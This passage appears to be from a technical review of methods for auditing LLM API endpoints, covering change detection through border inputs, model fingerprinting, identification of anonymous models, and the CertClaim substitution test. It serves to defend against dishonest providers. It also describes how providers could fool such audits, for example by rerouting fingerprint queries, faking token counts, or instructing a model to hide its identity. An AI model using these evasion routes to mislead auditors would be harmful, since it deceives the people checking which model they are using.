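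$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.01/T}}$$

The next table compares the tied prompt with a prompt whose leading token is one logit ahead. It also gives the number of answers an auditor would need to detect the change in the tied prompt, if they knew the original probability was exactly 0.50.

| Temperature | Tied tokens, before and after | Answers needed | Leader one logit ahead, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
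| 1 | 0.50, 0.5025 | about 310,000 | 0.731, 0.733 |
| 0.01 | 0.50, 0.73 | about 35 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.50, almost 1 | about 6 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Lowering the temperature makes the change in the tied prompt obvious and hides it completely in the other one.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a small change moves the weights in some direction, and let $u_i$ be how fast the logit of token $i$ moves as a result. Let $p$ be the model's token probabilities at temperature $T$. The signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test is then given by

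$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(u)}{T^2}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_p(u)$ is the variance of $u_i$ when token $i$ comes up with probability $p_i$. The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to $\mathrm{SNR}^2$.

Now let $k$ be the number of tokens that share the highest logit. The theorem describes what happens as the temperature approaches zero:

$$k = 1:\ \mathrm{SNR}^2 \to 0 \qquad\qquad k \ge 2:\ \mathrm{SNR}^2 \to \infty$$

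The second result holds only if the change moves at least two of the tied logits by different amounts, since otherwise they would all stay tied. Almost every direction of change meets this condition.

The two-token case, where the variance is $p(1-p)(u_1-u_2)^2$, shows why. If the tokens are tied, $p(1-p)$ stays at 1/4 while $1/T^2$ grows without limit as $T$ approaches 0. If one token leads by a gap $\Delta$, $p(1-p)$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-\Delta/T}$, faster than $1/T^2$ grows. Chauvin and colleagues call this sharp split between detectable and undetectable changes a phase transition.

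Exact ties between logits are common in practice, though they would almost never occur if computers stored logits with unlimited precision. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties to rounding and to small variations in the logits between identical requests. Those variations can tip a near-tie either way, so the output for a border input may change with new hardware or software as well as with new weights.

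### From border inputs to an alarm

The method based on this idea is Black-Box Border Input Tracking, or B3IT.

1. Send very short prompts, usually a single token, three times each at temperature 0 or the lowest setting available. Keep any prompt that gets more than one first token.
2. Stop after finding five border inputs. Send each one 50 times to build a reference.
3. At each later check, send each one three times.
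4. For each prompt, measure the total variation distance between the new answers and the reference. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' frequencies. Average it over the five prompts.

Trying each prompt three times misses a quarter of the border inputs that split evenly between two tokens, because all three answers can match by chance. Chauvin and colleagues calculate that three is still the most efficient number of tries unless more than 75% of the candidate prompts are border inputs.

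Suppose half of a prompt's reference answers are "A" and half are "B". Three new answers that are all "A" give a distance of 0.5, while two "A"s and one "B" give 0.17. A model that now always answers "A" gives a distance of 0.5 every time, but an unchanged model also does so a quarter of the time. Using several prompts helps because, with an unchanged model, five such prompts would all reach 0.5 only about once in 1,000 checks.

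A simpler rule would raise the alarm whenever a token appears in one set of answers and not in the other. If $k$ tokens are equally likely and nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm with $n_1$ reference answers and $n_2$ new ones is at most

$$k\,(q^{n_1} + q^{n_2})$$

where $q = 1 - 1/k$ is the chance that a single answer is not one particular token. With two tokens and 50 reference answers, this is 25% for three new answers and 0.2% for ten. An auditor who wants to rely on one prompt therefore has to send it more often.

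Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine models, using a version of TinyChange extended to include even smaller changes. B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, which they strengthened by running it at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Log probability tracking remained somewhat more accurate than B3IT, as expected, because it uses more of the model's output.

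B3IT detected a single step of full fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87, which is impressive for such a small change but still leaves many errors. If the scores for changed and unchanged models followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unchanged models would catch only about half of the changed ones. Repeated checks can improve on that because the change persists.

### Results on live endpoints

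Many more services have border inputs than provide log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 of the cheaper endpoints on OpenRouter, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found a border input on 95 endpoints (73%) with 1,000 candidate prompts, and on 99 (76%) with 2,000. When they also paid for some hidden or visible reasoning before the answer, the total rose to 102 (78%). The search failed on two gpt-oss endpoints at Amazon because the service hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

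A border input for one model is barely more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model. Even when two providers serve the same model, the odds are only 2.4 times higher. Auditors therefore must search each endpoint separately, and may need to search again after a change breaks the ties.

For continuous monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues used an earlier list of 93 endpoints and found border inputs on 53. They checked these 53 daily for 23 days and detected changes lasting at least four days on eight of them. Hourly checks would have cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year.

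Eight changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate from log probability tracking. The two rates are hard to compare because the endpoints, dates and thresholds all differed. With only eight events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one to almost five changes per endpoint per year.

One of the eight has a known cause. In January 2026, as it had publicly announced, Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model with twice as many parameters. Together AI's *Deprecations* describes a policy of redirecting an endpoint after three days' notice when the replacement is an upgrade within the same lineage. The company says it will not redirect automatically for more substantial changes, because a silent redirect "would be misleading".

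Together AI classes the Mistral switch as an upgrade, while Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, calls the replacement "entirely different". For evaluation purposes Chauvin is right, because test results for a 7-billion-parameter model are a poor guide to one twice its size. A public announcement may also not be enough, because a customer's program could have kept requesting the old name and receiving answers without anyone noticing.

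Together AI also redirected DeepSeek-V3-0324 to DeepSeek-V3.1 that month. B3IT flagged changes to the same model at two other companies, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, and Chauvin and colleagues guess from the timing that these companies may have made a similar switch.

In the live data, the number of requests needed to find a border input approaches a limit as the temperature falls towards zero, but on many endpoints it jumps to a different value at exactly zero. The jump is unexplained, though Chauvin and colleagues suspect that providers' software treats zero as a special case. The theorem describes temperatures approaching zero, so it may not fully describe what happens at exactly zero, the setting B3IT normally uses.

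### Using the same prompts everywhere

An auditor can avoid the search for border inputs by sending more requests. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends a fixed set of prompts to every endpoint. Each check takes 800 requests and uses only the first token of each answer. The software converts these tokens to vectors, measures how far their distribution has moved since a baseline, and uses a permutation test to assess whether chance could explain the shift. It then combines evidence from successive checks using a method designed for repeated testing.

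Leshin and colleagues tested five kinds of change on a model they ran themselves. They detected four at the first check after the change, including a switch to an 8-bit copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The fifth, a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect. There were no false alarms, but five short trials are too few to show how rare false alarms would be over a year.

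On live services, results varied greatly between providers of the same model. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's Kimi-K2 endpoint detected a change, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, never did. DeepInfra may have been spreading requests over servers with different hardware or software, so that each check reached a different mix of servers. This is more plausible than DeepInfra replacing the weights every few hours.

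### What an alarm leaves open

In December 2025 Stability Monitor flagged a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Without that confirmation, the alarm could have been mistaken for evidence of a new model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) likewise acknowledge that their text-based test cannot distinguish a swapped model from other changes in the service.

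The size of the measured shift also doesn't reliably indicate whether the change matters. New hardware with no practical effect on users might trigger an alarm, as might fine-tuning that weakens the model's refusals. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose both kinds of change, since any systematic change can affect someone's results, and that users can then check their own applications.

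A negative result is also ambiguous, because the test can miss real changes. A provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which would leave the first token unchanged. A filter that redirects only biology questions would probably ignore the letter "x". One request an hour also gives little chance of noticing a fault that affects only a few requests. When Anthropic's routing bug was misdirecting 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 traffic, an hourly prompt would have reached a wrong server about once every five days.

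Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend using first-token monitoring as a cheap way to decide when to run fuller tests. A benchmark can then show whether the change affected the model's performance, although small effects are hard to confirm. GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on GardenBench, a set of everyday tasks that costs less than $50 per run, fell slightly in late July 2026, and OpenAI announced changes to the model on 29 July. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) suggest that these changes caused the fall. But in their main study, in August, day-to-day variation was large enough to reorder the top three models, so the July fall could also have been due to chance.

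## Can an auditor tell which known variant is answering?

An auditor with a catalogue of fingerprints can usually tell which base model is behind an endpoint. Identifying the exact variant is harder but often possible if the variant is in the catalogue. If it isn't, current methods tend to mistake it for a closely related one.

### Lineage and instance fingerprints

A fingerprint meant to trace a model's lineage should still match after changes such as fine-tuning, but a regulator checking one instance needs to detect those changes. Most research has focused on tracing lineage, to protect intellectual property. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), counts a model as derived from another if it inherits a substantial portion of the other's learned parameters, even after fine-tuning or quantization.

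### LLMmap

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built *LLMmap* for security testers who want to know which model is behind a chatbot. They looked for questions that different models answer differently, but that any one model answers in much the same way whatever its system prompt or temperature. "Who created you?" works well even though the answers are often false, because a consistent false answer identifies a model as well as a true one. The model SOLAR, for example, wrongly answers that it comes from OpenAI. Harmful requests also work, because each model has its own way of refusing and system prompts seldom change it.

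LLMmap identifies a model version from its answers to eight questions, which a search picked from about 50 candidates because they worked best together. It converts each question and answer into a vector and passes the vectors to a small neural network trained on answers from 42 model versions under many configurations. It identified the right version 95.3% of the time under configurations it had not seen in training. With only three questions, it was right about 90% of the time.

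LLMmap's lowest accuracy was about 85%, for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it sometimes confused with a fine-tuned variant called Smaug. It recognized Smaug 92% of the time, so LLMmap can separate a variant from its parent when it has been trained on both. When the variant is not in its library, the parent is probably the nearest match. This would explain why the standard version of LLMmap generally labels abliterated models as the originals.

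LLMmap has done much worse in other researchers' tests. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), it ranked the correct parent first for only 5 of 22 derived models and in the top three for 11.

### Fingerprints from refusal directions

Auditors who can see a model's internal activations have stronger evidence. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the difference between a model's internal response to harmful prompts and its response to harmless ones. At each layer $\ell$, they average the activations at the last token of the harmful prompts, $\mu_\ell^{(h)}$, and of the harmless ones, $\mu_\ell^{(s)}$. The refusal direction is the difference, scaled to length one:

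$$r_\ell = \frac{\mu_\ell^{(h)} - \mu_\ell^{(s)}}{\lVert \mu_\ell^{(h)} - \mu_\ell^{(s)} \rVert}$$

The fingerprint is the average of these directions over the middle layers. Two fingerprints have a cosine similarity of 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Compared with the base model | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Quantized copies | 0.97–0.99 |
| LoRA variants | 0.80–0.96 |
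| Fully fine-tuned variants | 0.68–0.93 |
| Merges with other models | 0.67–0.79 |
| Two jailbroken variants | about 0.5 |
| Independently trained models | below 0.1 |

Xu and Sheng tested 76 derivatives of six model families, and the fingerprint matched every one to the right family. The test may have been fairly easy, because two other methods that use a model's internals were also right about every model in a smaller set of 48 derivatives. The 76 were popular models that people had quantized, fine-tuned or merged, and heavier changes weaken the fingerprint. A pruned version of Llama 3.1 had a similarity of only about 0.3 with other members of its family.

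The method probably detects inherited weights more than similar safety behaviour. A derivative keeps its parent's arrangement of which internal numbers represent what, but nothing determines that arrangement in advance when developers train a model from scratch. Two unrelated models can therefore refuse the same requests and still have refusal directions no more alike than two random directions.

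The jailbroken variants' similarity of 0.5 is still high enough to identify the family, and the fall from near 1 is a warning to a safety auditor that something has changed. But the auditor can't tell from the score what changed, because a distilled member of the Llama family (trained to imitate another model's answers) scored a similar 0.57 against a quantized one.

### Lineage from text alone

Shao and colleagues also built LeaFBench, a benchmark of 149 instances from seven base models. It covers 13 kinds of modification. Some change the weights, such as fine-tuning, and others change only the setup, such as a new system prompt. The task is to tell whether one model in a pair derives from the other or the two are unrelated.

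Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, do this by comparing how two models react to typing errors. They take four programming questions and make four misspelled versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters. Each model answers every version ten times, for a total of 200 answers. An embedding model turns the answers into vectors, and SetPrint records how each misspelling shifts the average answer. This gives 16 shifts per model, each scaled to length one. If $r_i^S$ is the source model's shift for misspelling $i$, $r_i^T$ is the suspect's, and $\bar r^S$ and $\bar r^T$ are the two models' average shifts, the score is

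$$\tau = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(r_i^S - \bar r^S\right)\cdot\left(r_i^T - \bar r^T\right)$$

A high score means the same misspellings shift both models' answers in the same direction. Subtracting the averages removes what all of a model's shifts have in common. When Han and colleagues shuffled the suspect's shifts so that they no longer lined up with the source's, the AUC fell to 0.49, no better than guessing.

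The table compares SetPrint with LLMmap, model equality testing and ZeroPrint, an earlier text-only method from *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). It also includes two methods that need more access: REEF, which compares internal activations, and the weight-based method in *SELF* (2025). The last column shows the share of true derivatives that each method finds when it wrongly matches at most 1% of unrelated pairs.

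| Method | Evidence | AUC on LeaFBench | Derivatives found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | text | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| Model equality testing | text | 0.661 | 32.9% |
| ZeroPrint | text | 0.720 | 36.6% |
| SetPrint | text | 0.776 | 40.3% |
| REEF | activations | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| SELF | weights | 0.986 | 97.9% |

SetPrint is the best of these text-only methods, but at this strict threshold it would still miss about 60% of derivatives. SELF's much higher score covers only 65 of the instances, so the comparison is not exact, but the difference in coverage is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Model equality testing scores badly partly because it is designed to detect any difference between models, including between a parent and its derivative, and distinguishing those two counts as an error here.

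Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, report higher figures on an easier task that they designed. They hid 12 models behind 18 system prompts and tried to identify each model from a list of 27 candidates. AdaptPrint asks the service an ordinary question on the service's own subject and puts the same question to each candidate. It also has the candidates continue the first part of the service's answer, and it asks the service and the candidates a follow-up question. It then picks the candidate whose text is most similar overall to the service's.

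With three opening questions, AdaptPrint identified the correct variant 80.6% of the time, compared with 48.1% for ZeroPrint and 36.6% for LLMmap. With one question, it was right 56% to 66% of the time. Each identification cost about four cents. AdaptPrint's questions are also less likely to trigger filters. A standard guardrail flagged none of its 48 questions as jailbreak attempts, but flagged four of LLMmap's eight.

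Li and colleagues also tested AdaptPrint on two LoRA variants of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them medical, under six sampling settings each. It traced them to their parent in eight of the 12 trials. An auditor checking whether the medical variant had replaced the original would not have learned of the swap from the answer "Llama 3.1 8B".

### FLIPS

Richardeau and colleagues designed FLIPS to detect such changes. It relies on language models being bad at producing random sequences, with each instance deviating from randomness in its own way.

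1. Ask the instance for 500 symbols drawn at random from a set of two, such as "car" and "sun", and convert the answer to 0s and 1s.
2. Compute 57 statistics for the sequence. Of these, 31 come from a standard set of tests for random-number generators. The others are its length and 25 simpler measures, such as how often it switches symbol. The sequence 0110001011 switches at five of nine possible places.
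3. Use a classifier, trained on about 300 sequences from each catalogued instance, to estimate the probability that each instance wrote this sequence. Repeat for all the answers and add up the logarithms of the probabilities.
4. Take the base model of the highest-scoring instance. A second classifier, trained only on that model's instances, then chooses among them.

Adding logarithms lets weak evidence accumulate. If every answer is 1.5 times as likely under one instance as under another, 32 independent answers are together about 430,000 times as likely under the first. The classifier's estimates are imperfect, so the real factor is smaller.

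Chance plays only a small part in these sequences. For most of the symbol pairs that Richardeau and colleagues examined, the two options were within a factor of two of each other in probability at fewer than a quarter of the positions. At the other positions, one option was clearly more likely, and which one depends on the model's weights, system prompt and settings.

The benchmark has 237 instances of 25 open models, with different temperatures, system prompts and levels of compression, plus five abliterated models. FLIPS identified the exact instance 60.1% of the time from eight answers, 76.6% from 32 and 82.6% from 64. It almost always got the base model right, but some variants were much easier to recognize than others.

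| Instance | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.4 | 97.7% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 71.5% |
| System prompt asking for harmful answers | 86.2% |
| System prompt describing a conservative user | 57.3% |
| System prompt describing a liberal user | 55.0% |
| 4-bit weights, temperature 1.0 | 86.6% |
| 8-bit weights, temperature 1.0 | 60.7% |
| Abliterated | 75.4% |

An adapted version of LLMmap, retrained on the same instances, reached at most 33.4%. This comparison favours FLIPS, which had about 300 training samples per instance while LLMmap had 40. FLIPS also had 32 answers while LLMmap was limited to eight, although LLMmap had stopped improving well before that limit.

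The paper's history is another reason for caution. Its first version reported 96.2% accuracy from eight answers, but the code had filled gaps in the data with the average for the same instance, calculated from training and test data together, which revealed the correct answer. Outside researchers reported the mistake. With it fixed, the original method reached only 24.6%, worse than LLMmap. Richardeau and colleagues then redesigned FLIPS, added statistics and collected more training data. The corrected results are much more believable, but the team improved the method on the same benchmark used to produce them, so accuracy on other models may be lower.

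FLIPS mistakes abliterated models for their originals less often than the standard LLMmap does, but it still failed to identify about a quarter of the samples from abliterated models. Some of those errors would lead a regulator to mistake a model without refusals for the safe original. The regulator could catch this mistake simply by sending the model a few harmful requests.

### When the true instance is missing

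All the FLIPS results so far assume that the variant being tested is in the catalogue, which researchers call the closed-set setting. Real catalogues are incomplete, since anyone can write a new system prompt or fine-tune a model. In the open-set setting, the method also has to recognize when no catalogue entry fits. A method that can't do this will name a wrong entry instead, which may have happened when the shadow API audit matched two supposed GPT-5 endpoints to a small open-weight model.

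Richardeau and colleagues removed 10% of the instances from the catalogue and tested FLIPS on all of them. It flagged 41.1% of the samples from missing instances as unseen. Only 22.9% of its flags were correct, and its overall accuracy was 65.9%. For 1,000 audited endpoints, 100 of them missing from the catalogue, those rates would give roughly these results:

| | Flagged as unseen | Given the right name | Given a wrong name |
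|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missing instances | 41 | – | 59 |
| 900 catalogued instances | 138 | 618 | 144 |

The auditor would have 179 flags to investigate, and 138 would be false alarms. Checking them would still find 41 of the missing instances, compared with about 18 from checking 179 endpoints at random. The 821 endpoints that received a name are a bigger worry, because about a quarter of the names would be wrong and nothing would distinguish them from the correct ones.

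The flags would be even less useful if fewer instances were missing from the catalogue. If only ten of 1,000 endpoints were uncatalogued and the error rates stayed the same, FLIPS would flag about four of those ten, along with about 150 catalogued endpoints.

Instances missing from the catalogue are hard to detect because most have a near-twin in it. In 91% of cases, FLIPS's top match differed from the true instance in a single respect, such as the temperature or system prompt. When Richardeau and colleagues removed these near-twins as well, the AUC for detecting unseen instances rose from 0.69 to 0.85. FLIPS is therefore better at detecting an unfamiliar model than an unfamiliar version of a familiar one, but a regulator would most often need to detect the latter. A wrong match may be harmless if the two instances differ only slightly in temperature, but it may matter if their system prompts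 differ.

LLMmap was also tested on both recognizing known models and rejecting unknown ones. After Pasquini and colleagues added a new model's signature to the library without retraining the network, LLMmap identified that model 81% of the time. A separate check for models with no signature in the library was right about 82% of the time. That looks better than FLIPS, but most of LLMmap's 42 entries were distinct models, while the FLIPS catalogue contains many nearly identical ones.

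A model served on different hardware or software might look like a different instance even with identical weights and settings. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that text answers alone can reveal the serving engine, the type of processor or the software that handles attention, with 76–80% accuracy in many setups. Richardeau and colleagues ran all their instances on one engine and one type of processor, so they did not test this.

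FLIPS also assumes an honest provider. A dishonest provider that recognized the request for random symbols could send it to another model. Richardeau and colleagues compare the method to a licence plate, which criminals can forge but which still identifies most cars.

### Identifying anonymous models

Some developers hide which model is answering. On 20 August 2026, a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, free to use and with no named developer. Users tried about 300 times to get it to reveal its identity and never got a credible answer. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) proposes a four-stage protocol for such cases that relies mainly on records and token counts rather than the model's style.

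1. Recover the model's original listing from a web archive, because developers may change the specifications later.
2. Compare the listing with the platform's catalogue to find models with the same limits and features.
3. Compare token counts to see whether the anonymous model and a candidate divide text in the same way.
4. Check the remaining candidates against the model's behaviour, such as its handling of images and its knowledge of recent events.

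Of the catalogue's 422 entries, 48 had the same context window as Ox Alpha, six of those also had the same output limit, and three of those also had the same reasoning settings. The three were Ox Alpha itself and two entries for GLM models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Xi reports that a last filter, for image and video input, left a single match. That match appears to have been Ox Alpha's own entry, since Xi also notes that Ox Alpha's public counterpart did not list video. The more useful result came one step earlier, when the only other entries left were both from Zhipu AI.

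The token comparison uses the token count each service reports, which covers the user's prompt plus any hidden instructions. If two services use the same tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), the user's prompt adds the same number to both counts, so the difference between them depends only on the hidden instructions and is the same for every prompt. Ox Alpha reported 102 tokens for one short question and 198 for a long Chinese text, and GLM-5.3 reported 75 fewer each time.

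An unrelated model, step-3.7-flash, also differed from Ox Alpha by exactly 75 tokens on the short prompts, but the difference ranged from 69 to 77 tokens over a larger set. Short prompts alone would have produced three false matches, while the full set produced none. GLM-5.2 also passed the full test, so a shared tokenizer identifies a family of models rather than a version.

Xi's measurements of 23 August suggested that Ox Alpha belonged to the GLM-5.3 line. Three days later, Zhipu announced that it was GLM-5.3-Flash. The behavioural evidence had been less helpful, because Ox Alpha's answers about recent events suggested an earlier version.

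This identification was impressive, but a safety auditor would need more. Xi had not predicted the Flash variant, which has a different architecture from earlier GLM-5 models, so test results for GLM-5.3 might not apply to it. The protocol also cannot detect quantization, because quantization leaves token counts unchanged. Xi ran the full protocol before the answer was known only for Ox Alpha, and kept dated measurements but did not publish a prediction in advance. In ten earlier cases, anonymous listings mostly matched the specifications of the models later revealed, which supports using listings as evidence but does not test the whole protocol.

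A dishonest operator could also falsify token counts. In a controlled experiment, Xi made a Kimi model report the counts expected from GLM-5.3, and it passed the token comparison. The behavioural stage exposed the deception because the model's answers identified it as Kimi. That clue would probably have been missing if the operator had trained or instructed the model to hide its name, as Ox Alpha's operator had.

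The protocol can end with "cannot attribute", unlike a classifier that has to choose from its list. Xi used that result for a model called Aurora, whose listed context window of 128,000 tokens was too common at the time to narrow the search. The listing for Big Pickle, which had stayed anonymous for more than eight months, suggested GLM-5 or GLM-5.1. Xi could not run the token comparison because the service did not provide usable counts, and left the identification at low to medium confidence.

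## Does a detected difference prove that the model was swapped?

A two-sample test can show that an endpoint's answers differ from the reference model's, but this doesn't prove a swap, because a provider can change the answers without replacing the model. It may switch off the model's reasoning, add a system prompt, or serve a low-precision copy that the developer published. Lu and colleagues found that existing tests often flag such changes as substitution, so they built CertClaim, a method that allows for these changes.

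### Honest changes that look like a swap

Even a mild change in how a model is served can alter most of its text. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compares small chat models with their compressed copies under greedy decoding. The 8-bit copies worded most replies differently, and the safety label changed on 3 to 10% of prompts, yet the overall rate stayed about the same.

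Lu and colleagues audited a coding service that claimed to run Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. The service did run it, in nine configurations taken from the developer's documentation and common practice: the default, a preset for reasoning, two presets with reasoning off, two system prompts, two 8-bit versions, and one with project notes added to the context. They also audited substitutes, including smaller models and altered copies of Qwen3.5-27B.

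They ran six existing tests with their published settings. One of these, IRIS (*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, 2026), sends the same request many times and flags the service if the average score of the answers passes a preset threshold.

| Test | Honest audits rejected | Substitute audits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 18.6% | 52.5% |
| Model equality testing | 22.2% | 40.0% |
| IRIS | 22.2% | 24.3% |
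| LLMmap | 48.1% | 30.0% |
| AgentProv | 50.9% | 96.2% |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 70.4% | 97.5% |
| CertClaim | 1.4% | 100% |

Model equality testing, the rank-based uniformity test and IRIS rejected every honest service that had reasoning off. Two of the nine configurations (22%) had it off, so model equality testing and IRIS probably accepted all the others. KBF instead wrongly rejected the reasoning preset in 67.5% of audits. LLMmap rejected honest services more often than substitutes.

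False accusations come mainly from comparing a service with only one configuration. For one model, Lu and colleagues found that comparing their evidence with the default configuration alone led to false accusations in 68.6% of honest audits, while comparing the same evidence with all nine configurations reduced the rate to 1.4%. For the seven other models they studied, the rates were 5.6 to 86.8% with one configuration and 0 to 7.1% with all of them.

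The 68.6% figure depends on the mix of configurations in the experiment. If most real providers keep the default settings, an auditor would accuse far fewer of them, but some tests would still almost certainly reject a provider that had switched reasoning off.

### Why more testing makes it worse

Suppose the auditor gives each answer a score. In the default configuration, the claimed model's scores average $\mu_0$. With reasoning off, they average $\mu_0 + \delta$. Individual scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in both cases. The auditor knows $\mu_0$ precisely, collects $N$ answers with an average of $\bar{x}$, and computes

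$$z = \frac{\bar{x} - \mu_0}{\sigma/\sqrt{N}}$$

The test rejects the service if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For an honest provider with reasoning off, $z$ varies around $\delta\sqrt{N}/\sigma$ with a standard deviation of 1. If $\delta$ is positive, the chance of a false accusation is therefore about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{N}}{\sigma} - 1.96\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. If $\delta$ is a fifth of $\sigma$, this is 17% with 25 answers, 52% with 100 and 98% with 400. The auditor becomes more and more certain of a real difference and draws the wrong conclusion from it.

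The problem disappears if the auditor compares the same answers to those the claimed model gives with reasoning off. Then $\delta$ is zero, and the test wrongly rejects 5% of the time however many answers the auditor collects.

Lu and colleagues saw the same pattern on coding tasks. When they expanded the audit from one batch of tasks to four, the average false-accusation rate against the default configuration rose from 23.7% to 37.0%. Against all the authorized configurations, the rate never exceeded 3.9%.

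### Why a wider tolerance fails

Honest changes don't always have smaller effects than substitutions, so an auditor can't reliably tell them apart by ignoring small differences from the default.

Lu and colleagues measured how far each service's coding behaviour was from the default, in standardized units. Three of the authorized configurations had median separations between 4.6 and 13.5. The medians were only 1.7 to 3.1 for three models derived from Qwen3.5-27B: its official 4-bit copy, an edited version that preserves its behaviour, and a version with its refusals removed.

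Lu and colleagues tried the narrowest tolerance that accepted the honest configurations. They could find it only because they already knew which services were honest. Even this tolerance detected 26.3% of substitute audits overall and none of the three derivatives, including the model without refusals, which would be the worst one for a safety auditor to miss.

Lu and colleagues count the official 8-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B as authorized and the official 4-bit copy as a substitute. Providers and customers have to agree on which copies are authorized, for example in a service contract, because no statistical test can determine this.

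### How CertClaim works

CertClaim makes the allowed configurations part of the claim that it tests.

1. List every configuration the provider may use. Lu and colleagues used six to nine per model.
2. Run the claimed model on 4 to 16 batches of coding tasks in each configuration. An auditor can do this locally for an open-weight model, but needs the developer's own service for a closed one.
3. Give the suspect service at least one batch of similar tasks, using a scaffold that the auditor controls. A batch has three tasks, and the agent does each one twice with a single condition changed, such as whether the first test run fails with a temporary error.
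4. Collect several kinds of evidence. Some comes from the agent's work, such as how it alternates between reading, editing and testing. The rest comes from separate questions, including a version of the rank-based uniformity test.
5. For each configuration, work out how surprising each kind of evidence would be if the claimed model were running in that configuration. Combine the results into one p-value per configuration.
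6. Reject the claim only if every configuration fails.

Suppose there are $m$ kinds of evidence, and let $p_{g,j}$ be the p-value of evidence $j$ under configuration $g$. The combined value is

$$p_g = \min\left(1,\; m \cdot \min_j p_{g,j}\right)$$

The factor $m$ corrects for having $m$ chances to get a low p-value by luck. CertClaim rejects the claim at the 5% level if the largest $p_g$ is at most 0.05.

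CertClaim falsely accuses an honest provider only if it rejects every listed configuration, including the one the provider is using. If the p-values are valid, this happens at most 5% of the time, regardless of the audit's length or how much the other configurations differ.

### A case with two configurations

Suppose a provider may run a model with reasoning on or off, and the auditor has two kinds of evidence, the agent's working pattern and its word choice. One provider secretly serves a 4-bit copy. Another honestly serves the claimed model with reasoning off. The audits give these p-values:

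| Service | Compared with | Working pattern | Word choice | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | reasoning on | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 4-bit copy | reasoning off | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| Honest, reasoning off | reasoning on | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Honest, reasoning off | reasoning off | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

For the 4-bit copy, the larger combined value is 0.004, so CertClaim rejects the claim. For the honest service, it is 0.70, so CertClaim accepts it. An auditor whose only reference was the model with reasoning on would have accused both providers.

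CertClaim first combines the evidence within each configuration. This matters because an auditor who checked each kind of evidence separately, accepting any configuration that could account for it, would pass the 4-bit copy. A configuration with reasoning on would account for the copy's working pattern (0.60), and one with reasoning off would account for its word choice (0.40), but the service cannot have had reasoning both on and off.

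A similar case arose in the experiments, where the word choice of the real 4-bit copy at one temperature was close to that of the honest model with reasoning off. When Lu and colleagues served this copy in an authorized configuration, CertClaim detected it in every audit, while the alternative rule detected it in two thirds of them. The two rules detected substitutes in their default settings almost equally well, so the order matters mainly when a provider chooses settings to avoid detection.

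### How well it works

Lu and colleagues tested CertClaim on eight claimed models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in 18 combinations of model, scaffold and task set. CertClaim's average AUC was 0.992, and none of the six existing tests averaged more than 0.77.

The comparison was uneven because CertClaim had calibration data from every configuration, while the existing tests had data only from the default one. When Lu and colleagues gave the existing tests the same data, most of the tests' false accusations disappeared, but each test still missed some substitutes. Separate questions alone, including recalibrated versions of some existing tests, gave an AUC of 0.988, and coding behaviour alone gave 0.935. Much of CertClaim's advantage therefore comes from calibrating in every configuration and pooling tests that miss different substitutes.

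CertClaim's worst results were on Devstral, an open-weight coding model. Lu and colleagues mixed its weights with those of its previous release, and no method could reliably detect the mixtures that contained 25% or less of the older model. They also prove a limit that applies to any test with a guaranteed false-accusation rate $\alpha$. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how different two distributions are) between one observation from the substitute and one from the closest authorized configuration, detecting the substitute with probability $1-\beta$ takes at least

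$$N \geq \frac{2(1-\alpha-\beta)^2}{D}$$

observations. For 80% power at a 5% false-accusation rate, this is $1.125/D$, or at least 1,125 observations if $D$ is 0.001. Adding a configuration to the list can only keep $D$ the same or reduce it. A longer list therefore protects more honest providers but makes some substitutes harder to catch.

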